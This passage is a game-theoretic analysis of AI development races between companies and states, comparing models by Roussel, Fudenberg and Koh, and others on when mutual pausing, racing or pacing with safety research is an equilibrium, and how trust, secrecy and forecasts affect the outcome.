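The greater danger makes the race worse but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium only when the payoff from racing alone falls to 3, and even then a company loses nothing by racing. The main reason to expect a lower payoff is that dominance may require a very large lead. A rival slightly behind the frontier might still be able to defend itself, and it could catch up by copying the leader's methods, stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres. This argument is not conclusive, since AI might also improve the leader's defences.

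The payoff of 5 for mutual pausing is harder to justify. It includes the benefits of joint safety research, verification and lower military tension, which the rivals would get only if they cooperated well. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the greater danger only when both sides race. If a lone racer's system is also more likely to cause a catastrophe, as in the model with *p*, *W* and *D*, the payoff from racing alone should fall too. That could produce a stag hunt without any extra benefits from cooperation.

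### When one state is ahead

These models assume that the rivals are equal. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that one state leads, and find four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. Trust is a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Which world the states are in depends on the model's four inputs. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *a*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Here *a* stands for the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. A pausing state has a safety level *s* of 1, and a racing state has one of 0.85. Let *l* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, which depends on the capability gap, and let *b* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *s* is 0.85 and *σ* measures technological uncertainty. Then a state prefers to pause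 alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *al*(1 − *e*⁻ᵇ)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sal*(*e*ᵇ − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

In these formulas, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formulas give these results for equal states and for a leader whose gap is slightly larger than the 0.15 that a laggard could gain by racing.

| Case | Mutual pausing is stable if *C* is at least | Mutual racing is stable if *C* is at most |
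|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *a* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but *a* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the top row, but *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the top row, but one state leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Equal states with *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 are in the Trust world, where both outcomes are stable. The example with *W* = 10 and *D* = 90 falls in this range, since *C* is 4 when rescaled to these units. If one state leads by 0.2, neither outcome is stable when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader then pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise.

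A lead can therefore either support a mutual pause or undermine it. At *C* = 2, equal states could keep a mutual pause, but if one state were behind, it would break the pause. At *C* = 4, equal states might race or pause, but if one state were ahead, both would pause.

A high enough cost rules out mutual racing here, unlike in the model with *p*, *W* and *D*, because a pausing state keeps working on a safe system. In the case shown in the top row, it still has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival that races, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even if the other state races.

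Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, however, somebody always wins, so *σ* measures how far luck rather than capability decides the race. Their result supports the claim that a pause is easier when a burst of speed is less likely to change the winner. It is much weaker evidence about a race in which everyone might fail.

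### How much the disputed inputs matter

The winner's advantage combines a gain from winning with a loss from coming second. To separate them in the model with *p*, *W* and *D*, suppose that a side loses *L*, rather than *W*, when its rival wins safely. The payoff from racing alone is still (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so mutual pausing becomes stable at the same threshold as before. Fear of the rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma here, because a rival that pauses can't win. But it makes pausing alone worse, so each side needs more confidence in the other before it pauses.

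If a company loses very little by coming second, a low-risk race can become a deadlock. With a 5% risk and *L* = 0, two racing companies each have an even chance of winning 10 and lose nothing if the other wins safely. Each expects 0.95 × 5 − 4.5 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0 it would get from a mutual pause.

Fear of coming second has a larger effect in the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, where a mutual pause slows the race without stopping it. A state that pauses may therefore still lose to a rival that has also paused. Racing reduces that risk, so the worse it is to lose, the more tempting racing becomes. The forecast depends on whether a proposed pause would stop everyone from building the system or only make them build it more carefully.

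The threshold for *p* depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If the catastrophe is as bad as the win is good, a mutual pause is stable only when the risk is at least 50%. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save them may value a safe win almost as much as they fear a catastrophe, while a government content with its position may see little to gain from winning.

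The forecast also depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five largely independent dangers: takeover by AI with harmful goals, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be 14%. With *D* = 9*W*, an analyst who counted only takeover would forecast a race, while one who counted all five dangers would find that a pause could hold.

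Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that the equilibrium depends on risk, in a model where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the leading system gets ahead of it. They can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by keeping level with safety research. If the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is.

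For two firms level with each other and with safety research, the choice between racing and keeping pace with safety depends on how the extra growth from racing compares with the risk of disaster. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety. Racing together is then better for both firms if the effective risk of disaster is below 10% a year, as in a deadlock, and worse if the risk is higher. The firms in this model lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they also cared about the harm to society. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

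The last disputed input is whether the loser's system is also dangerous. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, but acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system. Suppose that if both companies race, both build their systems, and each system is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the other. Suppose also that an unsafe system belonging to the loser causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, even if the winner's is safe.

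A company that joins the race now adds to the danger. If the winner's system is safe, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, there is a further risk of *rp* from the loser's. Joining still improves the company's expected result by (1 − *p*)*W* because of its better chance of winning, but costs it (1 − *p*)*rpD*. Pausing is therefore the better reply to a racing rival if

*p* > *W*/(*rD*).

With *D* = 9*W* and *r* = 1, pausing becomes dominant at a risk of about 11%, just above the level at which mutual pausing first becomes stable, so the stag hunt almost disappears and the forecast changes from a race to a pause within about one percentage point of risk. If *r* is 0.5, pausing becomes dominant at 22%, and if *r* is below one ninth, it never does. The result also depends on the two systems failing independently. If both companies use the same methods and their systems share a flaw, the loser's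 system adds no danger, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

The forecast therefore depends as much on whether a winner could prevent a dangerous second system as on the probability that the first one is dangerous. Aschenbrenner's argument suggests that a winner could, because complete dominance would let it stop its rivals. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt such dominance, the case for racing is weaker, both because winning is worth less and because the loser's system is more of a threat.

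### Perceived payoffs decide the game

A forecast depends on the payoffs the players believe they face. If an AI system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but both companies believe the chance is 5%, they will act as if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, each expects to gain 5 by racing alone, although its true expected payoff is −10. Two analysts who attribute to these companies different beliefs about *p* may therefore make different forecasts even if they agree about strategy, because they are solving different games.

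Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is at a 10% risk, and many researchers fall on each side of it. But the researchers were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, whereas *p* is the risk from the system that wins a race.

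Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite expert statements since 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 28 countries and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they are only indirect evidence of the payoffs of the people who would decide whether to pause, because a government can found an institute to study a risk and still judge that winning is worth the risk.

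Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits the same way, and note that different perceptions would change the game. If one country puts *p* at 5% and the other at 20%, racing is the dominant strategy for the first, while the second would pause if it could count on the first to pause too. The second country's choice then depends on what it knows about the first country's beliefs.

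## When a race has more than one equilibrium

Knowing every payoff in a stag hunt isn't enough to predict what the players will do. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a safe win is worth *W* = 10, and a catastrophe is a loss of *D* = 90, then mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both pass Nash's test for a rational prediction, because a company that believed either forecast would have no reason to act against it.

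Roussel and colleagues describe coordination as the barrier in such a game, because each state fears pausing while its rival races to a risky victory. To forecast which of the two equilibria will occur, an analyst needs a theory of what each player expects the other to do. Economists call this problem equilibrium selection.

### How much trust a pause needs

Let *q* be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will pause. Whatever the rival does, racing improves the company's expected result by (1 − *p*)*W*, because it raises the chance of winning with a safe system. Racing also brings an expected loss of *pD* from catastrophe, but only if the rival pauses, since a racing rival creates that risk anyway. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing if *q* · *pD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*, or

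*q* ≥ *q*\* = (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*).

The table shows *q*\* when *D* = 9*W*, and the expected payoff from each choice for a company with *W* = 10 if its rival is equally likely to pause or race.

| Probability of catastrophe | *q*\* | Pausing, at even odds | Racing, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | −9.8 | −6.4 |
| 16% | 58% | −11.4 | −10.2 |
| 20% | 44% | −13.0 | −14.0 |
| 30% | 26% | −17.0 | −23.5 |
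| 50% | 11% | −25.0 | −42.5 |

Below a 10% risk, *q*\* is greater than 1, so a company would not pause even if it were certain that the other would, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Just above 10%, a mutual pause is an equilibrium, but each company would pause only if it were almost certain that the other would too.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each company pauses with probability *q*\*, leaving the other indifferent between pausing and racing. This equilibrium is an odd forecast, because the companies pause less often as a catastrophe becomes more likely. It is also unstable, because pausing is the better choice if rivals pause slightly more often than *q*\*, and racing is better if they pause slightly less often. Players who learn from experience would drift away from it towards one of the other two equilibria.

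### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection with two main criteria. One is payoff dominance: an equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Mutual pausing payoff-dominates mutual racing in every stag hunt, so by this criterion the two companies will pause at any risk above 10%.

Risk dominance takes account of what a player loses by being wrong about the other. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which each player uses the strategy that does better against a rival equally likely to choose either strategy. Pausing is therefore risk-dominant when *q*\* is below one half, which happens when *p* is above 2*W*/(2*W* + *D*). If *D* = 9*W*, this threshold is about 18%. When *p* is between 10% and 18%, the two criteria give opposite forecasts.

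At a 12% risk, for example, each company would be 10.8 better off if both paused than if both raced. But racing when its rival pauses leaves a company only 2 worse off than pausing would, while pausing when its rival races leaves it 8.8 worse off than racing would. A company with no idea what its rival will do should therefore race.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) explains that Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. The argument for this is that if one equilibrium is plainly better for everybody, rational players should expect each other to choose it. Crawford replies that a player must also believe that this is obvious enough for the other players to rely on it.

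The companies can't settle the matter just by talking. At a 20% risk, a company that intends to race gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to pause and has a reason to promise falsely that it will pause too. A promise is therefore weak evidence that a company will pause, unless its rival can check.

Fear of coming second can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant, though it doesn't change the risk at which a mutual pause becomes stable. At a 20% risk, if *L*, the loss from a rival's safe win, rises from *W* to 3*W*, the trust that a pause requires rises from 44% to 62%, which makes racing risk-dominant. A government that thinks defeat would be ruinous may therefore race even when a mutual pause would be stable.

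### Focal points

Players can also coordinate on something the payoff table leaves out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Those answers had no higher payoff than others, but they stood out, and people expected them to stand out to others too. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

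Thomas Schelling applied the idea of focal points to limits in war. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, AI developers could converge more easily on stopping one clearly defined activity than on being moderately careful. But racing can be focal too, especially if the companies are already doing it and would have to agree on what a pause means before they could start one. Focal points depend on what people happen to notice, so they are often easier to identify after the event than before.

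### Small private doubts

Another argument for risk dominance doesn't require players to begin with even odds. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They showed that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

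*Global Games*, a set of lecture slides by Yildiz, gives the example of two partners who each decide whether to invest. Each gets *θ* if both invest, a partner who invests alone gets *θ* − 1, and one who doesn't invest gets 0. If *θ* is between 0 and 1 and both know it exactly, both investing and neither investing are equilibria. But if each sees *θ* with a small private error, each invests only if its own estimate is above one half, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A partner whose estimate is exactly one half thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects *θ* − 1/2 from investing, which is zero at that point.

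Suppose that each company in the AI race privately estimates the probability of catastrophe with a very small error. A company whose estimate is below 10% races whatever it expects its rival to do. A company whose estimate is just above 10% would pause only if it were nearly certain that its rival would pause too. But it thinks there is about a 50% chance that the rival's estimate is lower than its own, and so in or very near the range where the rival is sure to race. It therefore races. Racing is then the only sensible choice for a company with a slightly higher estimate, and the same reasoning repeats up to about 18%, where a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough to justify pausing.

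The same steps can run downwards from high estimates, but only if pausing is dominant at some level of risk. In this matrix, pausing is dominant only if a catastrophe is certain. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, pausing would become dominant at a high enough risk, and the downward steps could begin. The argument therefore supports the forecast of a race below 18% more firmly than the forecast of a pause above it.

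This argument depends on the estimates being private. If both companies used the same published figure for the risk, and each knew that the other did, neither would have these doubts about the other, and both equilibria would return.

### What players chose in the laboratory

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested selection with a larger version of the stag hunt. As Crawford describes the experiments, undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without communicating. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned only $0.10.

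Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and everyone does best when that level is 7. After each round, the players learned the lowest effort in their group. In one set of rounds, the experimenters made effort free, so a player could never lose anything by choosing 7.

| Group | Cost of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 10 cents per unit | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
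| 14 to 16 people | Free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| 14 to 16 people, after the free rounds | 10 cents per unit | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs, with a new partner each round | 10 cents per unit | No clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | 10 cents per unit | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

The large groups reached the equilibrium that was worst for everyone, although payoff dominance predicts the best one. Crawford attributes this to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other players will do even when everyone knows the payoffs. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the same people chose the highest effort when it was free.

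Group size matters because a single low choice lowers everyone's payoff. If the only options were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would do at least as well on average as choosing 1 if there were at least a 50% chance that all the others chose 7. In a pair, the other player must be at least 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 16, each of the other 15 must be about 95% likely to do so, if they choose independently. Neither choice risk-dominates the other in a pair, which is consistent with the lack of a trend when partners kept changing.

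The same is true of the race matrix. Suppose there are five companies, those that race are equally likely to win, the winner gains *W* and each of the others loses *W*. At a 20% risk, a company should pause only if each rival, independently, is at least 80% likely to pause, compared with 44% when there is only one rival. A pause between two states is therefore easier to start than one among five companies, even if the stakes for each are the same.

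The fixed pairs are the closest laboratory match to a two-player race, and most of them reached the best equilibrium. But the students could lose a few cents on a bad round and try again, whereas a developer whose rival breaks a pause might not get a second chance. The students also couldn't talk or inspect each other's choices in advance, which AI developers can sometimes do.

Early events can also decide the outcome. *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) describes experiments that usually rewarded players for a high median effort in their group and for staying close to that median. Crawford reports that with groups of nine, the first round's median varied considerably between groups, but nearly every group then settled at the equilibrium that matched its first median. Two AI races with identical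 payoffs could likewise end differently because of what the developers did in the first few months.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

A game that has only one equilibrium when played once can have several when it is repeated. In the earlier example, companies A and B get 3 each if both pause and 1 each if both race, and a company that races alone gets 5. Suppose they choose again every year, and after each year the contest continues with probability *δ*. Both use a grim trigger strategy, pausing until someone races and then racing forever.

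A company that keeps pausing expects 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that races gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, for a total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pausing is at least as good if *δ* is 50% or more, so the threat of future racing can support a pause in a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing every year is still an equilibrium, and so are many other patterns. For example, if *δ* is high enough, the companies could take turns racing while the other pauses, which gives each an average payoff of about 2.5. The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published a proof. Roughly, if the players care enough about future payoffs, an equilibrium can give them any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. Here a company can guarantee itself 1 by racing. A lasting pause is therefore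 possible, but it is one equilibrium among many, so the forecast is much less definite.

If everyone knows which year is the last, A and B will both race in that year, because neither can be punished afterwards. Since both will race in the last year whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to pause in the year before, and so on back to the first year.

A decisive prize has a similar effect even if nobody knows when it will come. With *δ* at 90%, permanent pausing is worth 30 to each company, and cheating is worth 14. Suppose cheating also brings some chance of an immediate breakthrough that ends the contest and is worth 100 to the cheater. If that chance is above about 19%, cheating is the better choice, because the winner never faces the punishment, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

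People who disagree about what the winner gains will therefore disagree about whether repetition helps. Verity Harding, who writes about AI policy, said in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that AI has no "finish line" after which one nation has won. If she is right, a country that cheats will still have to deal with its rivals afterwards. But if superintelligence would give its first owner lasting dominance, threats to retaliate in later years would do little to deter cheating.

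### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race with no finish line, earning profits continuously until a disaster ends profits for both. A firm's development speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Firms that "pace" develop at speed *g*, which keeps their capability at the threshold.

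Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. The hazard may jump at the threshold and may rise as the leading firm's capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), but without risk. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger from racing as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual pattern of risk does. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and safety threshold.

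| Effective hazard | Equilibrium forecast |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, with no equilibrium in which level firms pace for ever |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, because always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains from even a brief slowdown, so it won't always race.

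If *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 20% and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 10% and 20%. When the effective hazard is between them, the payoffs alone don't determine the forecast. If *β* rises to 35%, so that each firm loses more from its rival's progress, the lower cutoff falls to 2.5% and the upper one stays at 20%. Stronger competition makes pacing possible at lower risks, because the firms gain less from racing together, but it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium.

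In the middle range, what a leader does depends on what it expects after its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. In the pacing equilibrium, it lets the rival draw level, and then both keep pace with safety. But if the rival will race forever, a leader that slows down gives up its lead without getting the rival to slow down in return. Slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial profits, while racing at once is worth 0.3448 times. That is only about 1.5% more, but it is enough to make the leader race.

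The pacing equilibrium doesn't produce restraint from every starting point. When two level firms are only a little above the threshold, they pause and wait for safety to catch up. If they are far above it, they would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to risk for too long, so they race even though their strategies call for pacing near the threshold. To apply the model, an analyst would need to know how far today's systems are ahead of safety, as well as the hazard and the growth rates.

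### What makes pacing easier

Higher risk and faster safety research favour pacing. Greater patience also favours it when the hazard rises during a race, because the worst risks then come later and impatient firms give them less weight. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

Faster safety research lets the firms grow faster without risk, so they gain less by racing. In the example with a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the cutoffs to 5% and 10%, which moves a hazard of 12% from the middle range into the range where pacing is the only equilibrium. The effect is weaker if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because faster safety research also keeps that distance smaller during a race.

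Fudenberg and Koh then let firms respond to the whole history of the race, as in the folk theorem. For a wider range of profit functions, and with a cap on the hazard, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when each firm prefers it to mutual racing, and a grim trigger is then enough to sustain it. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain permanent pacing. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races gets at least its payoff from mutual racing, which is already more than it would get from permanent pacing.

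Firms that respond to history can also both earn more than they would by pacing. If they are patient enough, and the hazard is constant and in the middle range, they can do this by taking turns developing above the threshold. This carries a risk of disaster that pacing avoids, so the equilibrium the firms like best may be worse for everyone else.

### Hidden capabilities

Rivals usually see a company's public products before they learn about its internal models. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create risk or become visible to the rival. A firm can therefore speed up unobserved for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

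The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With *α* at 40%, *β* at 20%, *g* at 0.5, a constant hazard above the threshold and future profits discounted at 30% a year, their formula gives these limits.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | About 6 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

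Secrecy does the most harm when the risk is barely high enough to support pacing. At higher risks, a firm has less to gain from a secret lead because a disaster is more likely to end the resulting profits. These results use Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that a firm wouldn't want to carry out. By that looser standard, all firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag and level of risk. More openness would therefore allow pacing but not guarantee it.

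Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

Racing may make such openness less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, companies or states that begin in the racing equilibrium could gradually lose the information they would need to leave it.

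### Forecasts that bring about a race

When both outcomes are equilibria, a public forecast can help determine which one occurs. Suppose two companies face a 20% risk, with *D* = 9*W*, and each thinks the other is 60% likely to pause. Both pause, because 60% is above the 44% required for pausing. A respected institute then predicts a race. If each company gives the prediction a 30% chance of being right and otherwise keeps its old estimate, it thinks its rival is only 42% likely to pause. Both then race and the prediction comes true, although a prediction that both would pause would also have come true.

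Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat both an actual AI race and the narrative of one as sources of risk. The dangers they consider include incentives to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. In the matrix, race rhetoric can lower *q* by making a rival's pause seem less likely and raise *L* by making second place seem worse.

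It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, such as competition for a limited pool of researchers and China's announced ambition to lead in AI. Rivalry could therefore cause both the rhetoric and the racing, so the two could rise together even if the rhetoric had no effect on the racing.

Some people who predict a race may also want one, or want the policies that go with it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. A government that knows about those interests should give such predictions less weight. But even a government that dismisses the predictions may race if it thinks its rival believes them.

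Actions can persuade a rival more than predictions do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases the chance that opponents race, so a state that speeds up because it expects a race helps create the evidence for one. An observer might then conclude that the race was inevitable. In *AI as a trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace objects to that kind of inference. Chess champions may play chess aggressively, but if all the prizes are for checkers, their moves don't make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, two racing companies might be in a prisoner's dilemma or in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, and their racing doesn't show which.

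A forecast can't select an equilibrium if each company has a dominant strategy. Below a 10% risk in the matrix, both companies race whatever anyone predicts. If the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's and fails independently of it, both pause at any risk above about 11%, and a forecast of a race will be wrong. Even in a stag hunt, a forecast changes the outcome only if it shifts the companies' beliefs enough. At a 50% risk, companies that initially think each other 60% likely to pause would race only if they thought a forecast of a race was more than 80% likely to be right.

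A forecast of racing is also weaker if one company can pause first, where its rival can see it, and can't quickly restart. At a 20% risk, the rival then gets 0 by pausing and −10 by racing, so it pauses too, and the first company can count on that. Finally, a forecast of a race may fail because governments believe it and change the game, by verifying a pause or penalising racing before the companies choose.

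## The most likely outcome and the best outcome

People who disagree about an AI race are often answering different questions: what will happen, what would be best, or what a single company or state should do. The answers can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose two companies face a 5% risk of catastrophe, with *W* = 10 and *D* = 90. Both will race, because racing is dominant, although both would be better off if neither did. An adviser who cared only about one company's payoff would tell it to race.

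*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts comments by two chief executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that addressed both the best outcome and the most likely one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

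### Three standards for the best outcome

Pareto efficiency is the least demanding standard for the best outcome, since several outcomes of the same game can meet it. Another standard is the highest total payoff, and a third depends on the interests of people who are not players.

Suppose the public, meaning everyone outside the two companies, gains 100 from a safe system, whichever company builds it. The table shows the payoffs at a 5% risk if the public would lose either 900 or 3,000 in a catastrophe.

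| Outcome | A | B | Companies' total | Public, if it could lose 900 | Public, if it could lose 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 5 | −14 | −9 | 50 | −55 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −4.5 | −9 | 50 | −55 |

If only the companies count, mutual pausing is Pareto efficient, but so is a race by A alone. That outcome is terrible for B, but any change from it would harm A. The companies' total payoff is highest when both pause, but adding their payoffs requires assuming that one unit is worth as much to A as to B. Pareto efficiency doesn't require that assumption.

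If a catastrophe would reduce the public's payoff by 900, the public does better with a race. The total for everyone is then 41 if both companies race and 0 if both pause. Mutual racing has the highest total of any outcome, though both companies would prefer a mutual pause. Counting the public also makes mutual racing Pareto efficient, because a pause would leave the public worse off. If a catastrophe would reduce the public's payoff by 3,000, mutual racing gives a total of −64, and a mutual pause is better for both companies and the public. The forecast is a race in both cases because the companies' own payoffs are the same.

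### Incentives, trust and harm to others

At a 5% risk, the companies have an incentive to race even if they trust each other to pause, so a mutual pause requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than 5 for racing would make a mutual pause an equilibrium, and a penalty of more than 9.5 would make pausing dominant. A penalty between those values would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the companies would still need to trust each other to pause.

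A higher risk of catastrophe changes the payoffs too, but it may not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes this to a "cancellation effect". In the matrix, the risk cancels out only if the rival is already racing.

At a 20% risk, a mutual pause is already an equilibrium, so mistrust is the only obstacle. The companies therefore need assurance that each will pause, which inspections could provide, rather than a penalty for continuing.

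The most likely outcome can be worse than the best one even when the companies get exactly what they want, because the public may be harmed. For example, in the deadlock that arises at a 5% risk when the company in second place loses nothing, each company gets 0.25 from mutual racing, or 0.5 between them. If the public would lose 3,000 in a catastrophe, it loses 55 from mutual racing. More trust between the companies would not help, because neither wants a mutual pause. The companies have to be made to account for the public's losses, for example through regulation or liability.

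The public's stake could be very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. No company could pay damages on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a weak deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists war and a loss of human control among the dangers of a race between the United States and China, and either could also harm people in countries that have no say in whether the two race.

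### From competition to mistrust

Incentives can cause trouble at one stage of a race and trust at another. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built. The risk of disaster comes from further development by the leading firm and ends once both firms have stopped.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20% a year, and the risk of disaster starts at 10% a year and doubles every two years. When both firms advance, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year, so the best joint outcome is for both to stop after two years, when the risk reaches 20% a year. But each firm ignores the profits its progress takes from its rival and compares the risk with its own 40% gain, so in equilibrium both stop after four years, when the risk reaches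 40% a year. The cumulative chance of disaster is then 58%, compared with 25% if they had stopped after two years.

After four years, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, a firm can stop without trusting its rival, because it knows the rival will see this and stop too.

The forecast is worse if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped and each fears that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose profit rates are the same as before, the risk is a constant 50% a year, firms discount future profits at 30%, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these forecasts.

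| Each firm's belief that its rival is rational | Equilibrium forecast for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 64% | Both race until disaster |
| 64% to 86% | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 86% | Both can stop at once, and the chance that both race until disaster has an upper limit that falls as trust grows |

At a belief of 95%, for example, the chance that two rational firms race until disaster is at most 10%.

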